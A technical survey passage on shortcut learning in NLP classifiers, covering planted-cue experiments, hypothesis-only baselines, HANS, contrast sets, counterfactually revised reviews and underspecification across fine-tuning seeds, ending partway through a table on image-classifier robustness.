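In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pre-training. They trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion. Each model then learned 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every negative sentence had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which one it had learned to use.

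In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, most of the models could learn each feature. However, models pre-trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the linguistic features. The researchers excluded the runs that failed a control. Among the rest, the models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule when both rules fitted the data. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule with any consistency, and it still often used the surface rule. The models therefore needed much less pre-training to represent a feature than to tend to use it.

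The researchers also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that followed the linguistic rule and contradicted the surface rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data was replaced. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised words, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples to switch.

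The type of surface feature also mattered a great deal. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples but relied heavily on capitalisation. The comparison is weaker because only RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web text, so the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words changed the kind of text as well as the amount.

### Predictivity against availability

Neither study shows how much a classifier should use the cue. If the core feature is imperfect, even the best classifier gives the cue some weight, as in the 95%/85% example. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity ρ (the probability that it points to the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it).

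Their inputs are vectors x of 100 numbers, built from a cue z_s and a core feature z_c:

x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and the factors α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Raising a feature's α makes it more available without changing how well it predicts the label. The researchers trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They scored each model's reliance from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (cue only). The shortcut bias is this score minus the optimal classifier's score, so it measures reliance that the statistics of the data do not justify.

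When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, they relied more on the cue than on the core feature, even though the cue was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was much smaller in models without nonlinear units. This is only somewhat reassuring for linear word-count classifiers, because a model with no bias still uses the cue as much as the training data justify, and it can fail badly when the cue's link to the label reverses.

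Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off in very wide networks with one hidden layer, using a simplified kernel and assuming little noise. When the cue is the more available feature, the network is more sensitive to it than to the core feature if

α_s·μ_s > α_c·μ_c

where μ is the distance of each class mean from the decision boundary and ρ = Φ(μ), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a cue that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The formula then puts the cue ahead once its α is about 24% larger. A cue that is right only 60% of the time would need an α about five times as large.

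Similar results held for ResNet-18, a standard image network. It classified pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and the researchers enlarged the circle to make its cue more available. The network relied too much on the circle even when the square's colour was the better predictor. In photographs of birds, the network used the background more than the optimal classifier would, and shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings. None of these experiments used text.

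In practice, a cue's predictivity and availability are not fully separable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that the measured availability of a cue rises with its correlation with the label. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues found that in small text networks, a cue unnecessary for the task became harder to extract from the trained network as its planted correlation weakened, while a necessary feature stayed easy to extract even when it was independent of the label. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) adds that training can suppress features the classifier does not use, even perfectly predictive ones. Researchers therefore need to measure extractability before training if they want it to help explain which features a model learns.

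### Words, styles and topics as cues

Inserted tokens and number sequences are much simpler than most of the cues in real text. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven types of cue in three review and emotion datasets. Some cues were words or phrases, such as "honestly", any of 15 phrases with that meaning, or the name of a country rather than a city. To plant cues of style, the team had the language model Llama 2 70B rewrite texts formally or casually, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In beer reviews, the task was to predict the mouthfeel rating, and the cue was the reviewer's comments on the beer's smell or appearance.

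A text's chance of receiving the cue depended on its label. At full strength (λ = 1), "honestly" went into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews and so on up to 100% of the five-star reviews. The training sets multiplied these percentages by a λ of 1, 0.8 or 0.6. The normal test set always used the full-strength pattern, and a second test set reversed it.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 9,500 Yelp reviews, or 4,500 for the style cues, and on 1,619 short Go Emotions comments with four emotion labels. BERT trained on the emotion data with "honestly" planted at full strength got 91.4% of the normal test set right but only 20.3% of the reversed one. The table shows the drop in accuracy from the normal test set to the reversed one, in percentage points.

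| Cue in Go Emotions | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 71.2 | 30.8 | 5.5 |
| Any of 15 synonyms | 40.8 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Country or city name | 57.8 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Formal or casual style | 58.8 | 23.0 | 12.6 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway style | 55.0 | 36.3 | 18.6 |

A stronger cue in training leads to more errors on the reversed test. The country and city names in the test sets did not occur in training, so BERT had learned the two categories and not just a list of names. At λ = 0.6, the style cues caused more errors than the word cues, although a simple search for suspicious words would be less likely to find the style cues.

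A shortcut can look much less serious on a test set that lacks the cue than on one that reverses it. On Yelp, BERT's accuracy was 63.4% when "honestly" followed the training pattern, 54.0% on the original reviews without the planted word, and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed.

BERT did not always use the cue fully. At every value of λ, no one-star training review contained "honestly", while every one-star review in the reversed test set did. A classifier that had fully learned this pattern would get all of those reviews wrong, which are a fifth of the test set. Yet at λ = 0.6 accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, so how informative a cue is does not by itself determine how much a network uses it.

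The same study fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). With cues at full strength, these models lost less macro-F1 than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons across 12 combinations of dataset and cue. The largest of the three exceptions was Llama 2 13B on Yelp, whose macro-F1 fell from 0.723 to 0.161 when the "honestly" cue was reversed, though this drop was not statistically significant. The advantage could also disappear with weaker cues. With "honestly" in the emotion data, Llama 2 7B lost 48.9 points of accuracy at full strength, while BERT lost 71.2. At the weaker strengths of λ = 0.8 and 0.6, Llama 2 7B lost 34.9 and 11.3 points, at least as much as BERT.

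These models differed in fine-tuning method as well as size. The Llama models were fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how strongly the same cues would affect current language models.

### Groups defined by cue and label

Researchers who already suspect a cue in an ordinary dataset can test for it without planting one. They group the examples by cue and label, then score the classifier on each group separately. Two datasets are commonly used for this. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments marked as toxic or not, the suspected cue is a term for a group defined by, for example, gender, race or religion. In MultiNLI, a benchmark for natural language inference, it is a negation word, which tends to accompany the label "contradiction".

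| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Label the cue suggests** | Toxic comment with an identity term; contradiction with a negation word | Toxic comment without an identity term; contradiction without a negation word |
| **Other label** | Harmless comment with an identity term; entailment or neutral pair with a negation word | Harmless comment without an identity term; entailment or neutral pair without a negation word |

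A classifier that followed only the cue would be right in the top-left and bottom-right cells and wrong in the other two. The bottom-left cell corresponds to Lovering and colleagues' s-only examples. Ordinary data often contains few such examples because the cue and the label tend to occur together.

Average accuracy can hide a failure in such a small group. Suppose a toxicity classifier produces the following results on 10,000 comments (the counts are invented for illustration):

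| Group | Comments | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, identity term | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| Toxic, no identity term | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |
| Harmless, identity term | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Harmless, no identity term | 7,500 | 7,440 | 99.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The classifier is right 95% of the time but flags 60% of the harmless comments that mention an identity, so its worst-group accuracy is 40%. These 500 comments make up only 5% of the test set, so the average would still be 95% if the classifier got all of them wrong and everything else right.

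Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on overall accuracy when the mix of groups changes, as long as the comments within each group stay similar. This is because overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the comments. On a forum where 70% of comments were harmless and mentioned an identity, and the other three groups made up 10% each, this classifier would be right 56.5% of the time. The guarantee covers only the cues used to define the groups, so a classifier could score well in all four groups and still rely on comment length.

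Accuracy estimates are also noisy for small groups. If accuracy is 40%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 comments and about 10 with 25. Low accuracy in a group does not prove that the cue caused the errors. Harmless comments about race or religion may be harder to judge, or their labels may be less reliable. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the cue and keep the rest of the comment the same.

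### Finding cues that nobody planted

Experiments with planted cues can show that a classifier is vulnerable, but not how common or strong such cues are in ordinary data. Few real words follow a label as closely as "honestly" did at full strength, though some natural cues are strong. In MultiNLI, 90% of the training examples whose second sentence reused the words of the first were labeled "entailment", according to a count by McCoy and colleagues that Lovering and colleagues cite. That figure describes one cue in one dataset, so researchers have to measure how common such cues are in each dataset.

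*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to search for shortcuts. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a short true-or-false test in code, which can then be run on the whole dataset without further judgement by the model. A second language model edits texts to test whether the classifier depends on a pattern. These edits restore some of the control of a planted-cue experiment, but the search can only find patterns that the first model proposes and can express in code. A word or punctuation mark is easy to express this way, while a style like Hemingway's is much harder.

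## Diagnostic tests on text classifiers: partial inputs and challenge sets

Researchers have mainly used two kinds of test to look for cues that nobody planted. A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained and tested on only part of the input, which should not be enough for the task. A challenge set consists of examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Much of the early work used natural language inference (NLI), because crowd workers wrote its largest datasets and left many cues in them.

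### How crowd workers left cues

Each NLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label is "entailment", "contradiction" or, if the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, "neutral". The Stanford dataset SNLI has about 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI has about 425,000 pairs and takes its premises from fiction, letters and other genres.

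Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Leaving out detail, adding a motive and negating something are quick ways to write entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses, respectively. When many workers use these shortcuts, the hypothesis alone becomes a clue to the label.

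To measure this, the team trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

Generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" pointed to neutral, and so did the word "because". "Nobody", "never" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, since a sleeping person contradicts almost any activity in a caption. "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Length also helped predict the label, since neutral hypotheses had a median of nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so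 fastText's score must have come from many cues.

The instructions may have made the problem worse. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors".

### Ten datasets without their premises

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, on the development set for MultiNLI and on the test set for the others.

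| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates filled from another dataset | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 57.5 | 61.1 |
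| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Relative to always choosing the most common label, the gains are largest on the two crowd-written datasets, but four of the others also contain usable signals. To find "give-away" words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word w occurs with each label l:

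p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In SNLI, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in examples labeled contradiction, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". In MPE, where the network did no better than always guessing the most common label, the words were spread much more evenly across the labels.

Few words in FN+ gave away the label, and the cue seems to have been whether the hypothesis was grammatical. The dataset's makers created each hypothesis by replacing a word in the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced broken sentences such as "That is the road the system works". The researchers checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled "entailed" and 50 that it had correctly labelled "not entailed". In the first group 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% in the second.

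In SPR, by contrast, many hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient, and the network correctly predicted that this was true of "experts" and false of "the campaign". This knowledge also holds outside the dataset, so a model that relies on it may still work when the data change. But the model skips the inference from premise to hypothesis that the task was meant to test.

### From a cue in the data to a shortcut in the model

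A classifier that receives both the premise and the hypothesis may or may not use the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier relies on. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" examples, which it had mislabelled. DIIN, the best of three NLI models given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues.

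These scores support only a weaker conclusion. The hard examples are the ones fastText gets wrong, so a model that had learned only fastText's rules would have scored close to zero on them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's task went wrong, notes that the difference in accuracy between a full model and a restricted one equals the share of examples only the full model gets right minus the share only the restricted model gets right. On SNLI, only DIIN was right on 24.0% of the test set (72.7% of the hard third), and only fastText was right on 4.4% (6.6% of the easy two-thirds). DIIN must therefore have used a lot of information that fastText did not. The hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues.

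In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested full models more directly. They edited the premise or other context in examples that a partial-input baseline had labelled correctly, so that a different label became correct. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The full models used the context, even when the rest of the input strongly favoured the original label. Srikanth and Rudinger still consider partial-input baselines useful, but not as proof that a model trained on data with cues has failed to learn the task.

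A low partial-input score can mislead as well. Suppose a code word appears at random in half the premises and half the hypotheses, and the label is "entailment" whenever both sentences contain it or neither does. Each sentence is uninformative by itself, so a partial-input baseline scores at chance, but a model that sees both could get every label right without understanding either sentence. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates the problem on synthetic and real data. In its examples from real data, the hypothesis that a boy is crying is a contradiction when the premise contains the word "camera" and an entailment when it does not. A classifier could learn this combination of words without knowing that people tend to smile for cameras.

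### A near-human score on arguments

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model is given a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. It must pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The other warrant, the distractor, always supports the opposite claim. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) gives an example in which the claim is that you should take an umbrella and the reason is that it is raining. The right warrant is that it is bad to get wet, and the distractor is that it is good to get wet.

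Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger version of the text encoder BERT on the task's 1,210 training examples. The best of 20 runs scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average of people without training in the task, and the median run scored 71.2%. These results surprised them because the task requires world knowledge that the examples do not supply.

They looked for single words that could give the answer away. A word is applicable to an example if it occurs in only one of the two warrants. With α applicable examples out of n:

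- Coverage = α / n
- Productivity = (applicable examples in which the warrant containing the word is correct) / α

The strongest cue was "not", with 64% coverage and 61% productivity over the whole dataset. In the test set its productivity was only 52%. A rule that picked the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessed would therefore have been right about 51.5% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

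BERT's best run reached 71.2% when given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75.0%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73.2%. Niven and Kao add these gains of about four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues explain BERT's entire 77% score. This sum is weak evidence because it compares the best runs of unstable models. The median score fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% when the reason was added, and to 50.3% when the claim was added instead.

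Their balanced test set is more convincing. For each example, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. Any rule that uses only the warrants is therefore right on exactly one example in each pair. BERT, still trained on the original data, averaged 50.4% accuracy and never exceeded 53.3%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The test shows slightly less, because a model that correctly related warrants to reasons but did not account for the negation in the claim would also score 50%. Still, BERT's near-human score clearly did not come from following the arguments.

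### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set for cues that involve both sentences, which a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect. They suspected that NLI models label a pair "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise in certain ways. Their set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three such heuristics:

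| Heuristic | When it predicts entailment | Example where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

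MultiNLI's training set favors these rules. It has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Those 261 are 0.07% of the training set, slightly less than the 0.1% of counterexamples that RoBERTa-base needed in one of Warstadt and colleagues' tasks. About half of the 261 also have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle that half with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

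For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. Where an example depended on how a verb can be used, they chose only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction.

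They then trained four models on MultiNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which uses a parse tree; and the smaller version of BERT. All four scored at least 93% on examples where the heuristics were right. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on examples where the heuristics were wrong, with chance at 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
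|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT answered "entailment" for almost every HANS example, so its average accuracy of about 55% over all six parts does not reflect random guessing. It gave this answer for every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although other work had found that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored close to 100%, so it had not failed because it was unable to represent the sentences.

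HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, and three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so difficulty alone would not explain the models' uneven errors.

The scores do not show which of the three heuristics a model learned. Every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so the lexical overlap rule alone would produce the same pattern on all three parts. The scores also vary between training runs of the same model, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

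### Small edits that change the label

Template sentences are unlike most real text. Classifiers can also be tested by editing real test examples just enough to change the correct label, while leaving most of the cues in place. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls this a sensitivity test. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label and checks that the prediction stays the same.

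Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) generalise the idea in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set C(x) is a sample of inputs x′ that lie close to a test example x, usually with a different correct label. Adversarial examples differ in that their edits keep the correct label. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it labels every example in it correctly. The researchers relied on expert judgement to decide which texts count as close. People who knew each dataset well made the edits, typically in one to three minutes each, without consulting a model.

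Gardner et al. (2020) made contrast sets for ten datasets. The table shows results for five of them, with scores in per cent (F1 for DROP, accuracy for the rest). Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

| Dataset | Task | Original test set | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
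| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence fits two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with numbers | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Each IMDb set consists of one original review and one edited version. BERT was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. If all the figures refer to the same reviews, it almost never got both versions wrong, because the two error rates add up to 22.0%. Almost all its errors then came from giving both versions the same label, as one would expect if it was relying on words that the editor had left unchanged.

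People scored 93.9% on the edited reviews and 94.3% on the originals, so the edits had not simply made the task harder. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, people lost 6.8 points, but the model lost 15.1. A good result on a contrast set proves little, since nobody can write every possible edit. The researchers say the method has only "negative predictive power", meaning it can show that a model is wrong near an example but cannot confirm that it is right.

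For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had already collected such edits on a larger scale by asking crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on original reviews then labelled both versions. The table gives their accuracy in per cent for two training set sizes.

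| Classifier | 1,700 reviews: original | 1,700 reviews: revised | 19,000 reviews: original | 19,000 reviews: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on TF-IDF | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| Naive Bayes (a probabilistic word-count model) | 74.9 | 47.3 | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| Bi-LSTM (a network that reads word by word) | 79.3 | 55.7 | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The word-count models fell to about chance on the revised reviews. Training the support vector machine on eleven times as much data raised its scores on both the original and revised reviews, but the gap between them narrowed only from 29 points to 27. The support vector machine had given large weights to genre words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the workers had no reason to change. BERT lost only about five points with either training set.

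The revised reviews have their own regularities. A support vector machine trained on them scored 91.2% on other revised reviews but only 58.3% on originals. Part of each drop may therefore come from a general difference between the two kinds of text, not just from reliance on cues in the originals.

The same researchers also had workers rewrite SNLI premises while leaving the hypothesis unchanged. Each hypothesis received two new premises, one for each label it did not originally have. A classifier that ignores the premise gives the same prediction for the original pair and both new ones. If that prediction matches the original label, it is wrong on both new pairs; otherwise it is right on one of them. A classifier with 69% accuracy on the originals should therefore score about (1 − 0.69)/2 = 15.5% on the new pairs, and Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4% for a hypothesis-only network.

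BERT, fine-tuned on all of SNLI with both sentences, fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on those with revised premises. If it had ignored the premises, it would have scored about 5% on the revised pairs, and no classifier that ignores them can exceed 50%. BERT was therefore using the premises, as Srikanth and Rudinger later found for full models, but it did so much less reliably than its SNLI score suggested. The revised pairs are also harder to learn. BERT scored only 66.3% on other revised pairs after fine-tuning on 3,300 of them, but 72.2% on original pairs after fine-tuning on about 1,700 originals.

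### Is every telling word an artefact?

These findings raise the question of which correlations a dataset should be free of. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a formal version of the strict answer mentioned earlier, that no single word should correlate with the label. In an ideal dataset, every label would be equally likely given any single word:

P(y | xᵢ) = 1/k for each of the k labels y and each word xᵢ

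Niven and Kao's balanced test set comes close to this ideal for the words in the warrants, but the ideal is generally hard to reach. The 2021 paper shows that when annotators are biased, realistic datasets move further from the ideal as they grow, and it derives a statistical test for finding the words responsible.

One way to run such a test is to take the share of a word's n occurrences that carry a given label and compare it with 1/k, where k is the number of labels. The difference is measured in standard errors, each equal to √[(1/k)(1 − 1/k)/n]. With three labels, "sleeping" has 108 occurrences, 88% of them with the same label, which is about 12 standard errors above 1/3. A word with 100,000 occurrences would be about 11 standard errors above 1/3 if only 35% of them had the same label. The test would flag both words, even though the second hardly helps predict the label. Significance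 therefore measures how certain a correlation is, not how much harm it can do, but Gardner, Merrill and colleagues report that the milder biases do affect models.

Eisenstein objects that this standard would rule out "amazing" along with "pizza". He also compared it with counterfactual invariance, which requires that a prediction stay the same when only an irrelevant attribute of the text changes. According to Joshi and colleagues, his toy example shows that neither property implies the other. The code-word example above illustrates one direction, because each word is uninformative by itself but the combination gives the label away. In the other direction, a classifier can ignore the type of food entirely even if "pizza" remains correlated with praise in the data.

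Invariance is not always the right goal. Joshi and colleagues argue that in language tasks, features that affect the label but don't determine it are more common than irrelevant ones. If adding "not" never changed a sentiment classifier's predictions, the classifier would pass an invariance test for negation but get many negated sentences wrong.

Deleting the examples that contain a cue does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a cue for the other two labels. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead, because the individual examples are correct and the problem is that cues are unevenly distributed across labels.

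### Using the tests on newer models

The HANS, contrast-set and revised-review scores come from models that date from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how often current models fail. Rerunning the tests on current models would not settle this, because the examples and their answers have been public for years and may be in the training data of any model trained on web text. HANS is especially vulnerable to this problem, since a model that has learned its 30 published types of example can answer new sentences of the same form. A high score could therefore reflect familiarity with the test, though a low score would still be informative.

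Results for fine-tuned and prompted models also need to be interpreted differently. HANS targets rules that help predict MultiNLI's labels, so a model that fails after fine-tuning on MultiNLI probably learned those rules from that data. If a prompted model fails, the cause could be its pre-training, the examples in the prompt or the wording of the question.

Newly edited examples avoid some of these problems. *Auditing Failure Attribution* describes a test that moves one cue in the record of an agent's actions but leaves the agent's error in place, so any change in the judging model's answer must come from the cue. The test also measures accuracy, because the model may depend on the cue even if its answer does not move with it.

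## Whether the in-distribution score predicts the out-of-distribution score across many models

A challenge set can reveal how one trained model fails, but researchers have to test many models on both familiar and new data to learn whether the one with the best in-distribution score is also the most robust. Such studies have reached opposite conclusions. The in-distribution score barely predicts the out-of-distribution score among copies of one network that differ only in their random seed, but it often predicts it almost exactly across hundreds of different image classifiers.

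### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MultiNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI examples, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples on average.

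The copies differed much more on HANS, whose hypotheses reuse words from the premise. The table shows their percentage accuracy on examples where "entailment" is the wrong answer.

| HANS examples | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Lexical overlap, passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |
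| Subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

A researcher who trained only one copy of BERT might have found that it never detects when subject and object are swapped, or that it usually does. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally good solutions and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that did well on lexical overlap and those that did badly occupy separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

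### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers with about the same in-distribution performance. If the classifiers whose expected loss on the training source is close to the lowest achievable behave differently on other data, the procedure may return a fragile one even though another is robust.

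This differs from the 95%/85% example, where the most accurate classifier has to rely on the cue. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure, and it should affect every well-trained copy in the same way. Retraining with new seeds helps distinguish the two problems, because underspecification makes scores on the new data vary between copies. BERT's scores varied in this way on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, while every copy failed on passive sentences. However, a failure shared by all copies does not prove a structural conflict, because training can favour the same cue every time even when a core feature would score just as well, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiments with linear and slab features.

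In their own experiment on language inference, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five separately pre-trained copies of the larger BERT 20 times each. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI. The rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07. Eleven other tests added spelling mistakes, irrelevant negations and similar complications, and the highest correlation between the MultiNLI score and accuracy on any of these was 0.43. Only three of the twelve correlations had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Most of the tests also correlated weakly with each other, so a model that did well on one did not reliably do well on the others.

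These low correlations are easy to overinterpret, because the models' MultiNLI scores were all within one percentage point. The correlation was only 0.11 even with MultiNLI's second test set, which has the same task but text from other genres. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar result without any deliberate shift, from fine-tuning the smaller BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a set of possible paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on the test set. Test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy was 0.21 points, so most of the differences came from the particular test examples.

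The seed experiments therefore show that we can't use in-distribution scores to rank models by robustness when those scores are nearly equal. They don't show whether a model that scores 90% in-distribution is likely to do better on out-of-distribution data than one that scores 70%.

### Image classifiers on a line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared models with a much wider range of scores. They evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. For the 78 models trained in the standard way, accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set other researchers had collected by a similar procedure. The r², the share of variation in the new scores that a fitted line accounts for, was 1.00. It was 0.95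 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They first converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 61%. They then fitted a straight line:

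Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

| Training source | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
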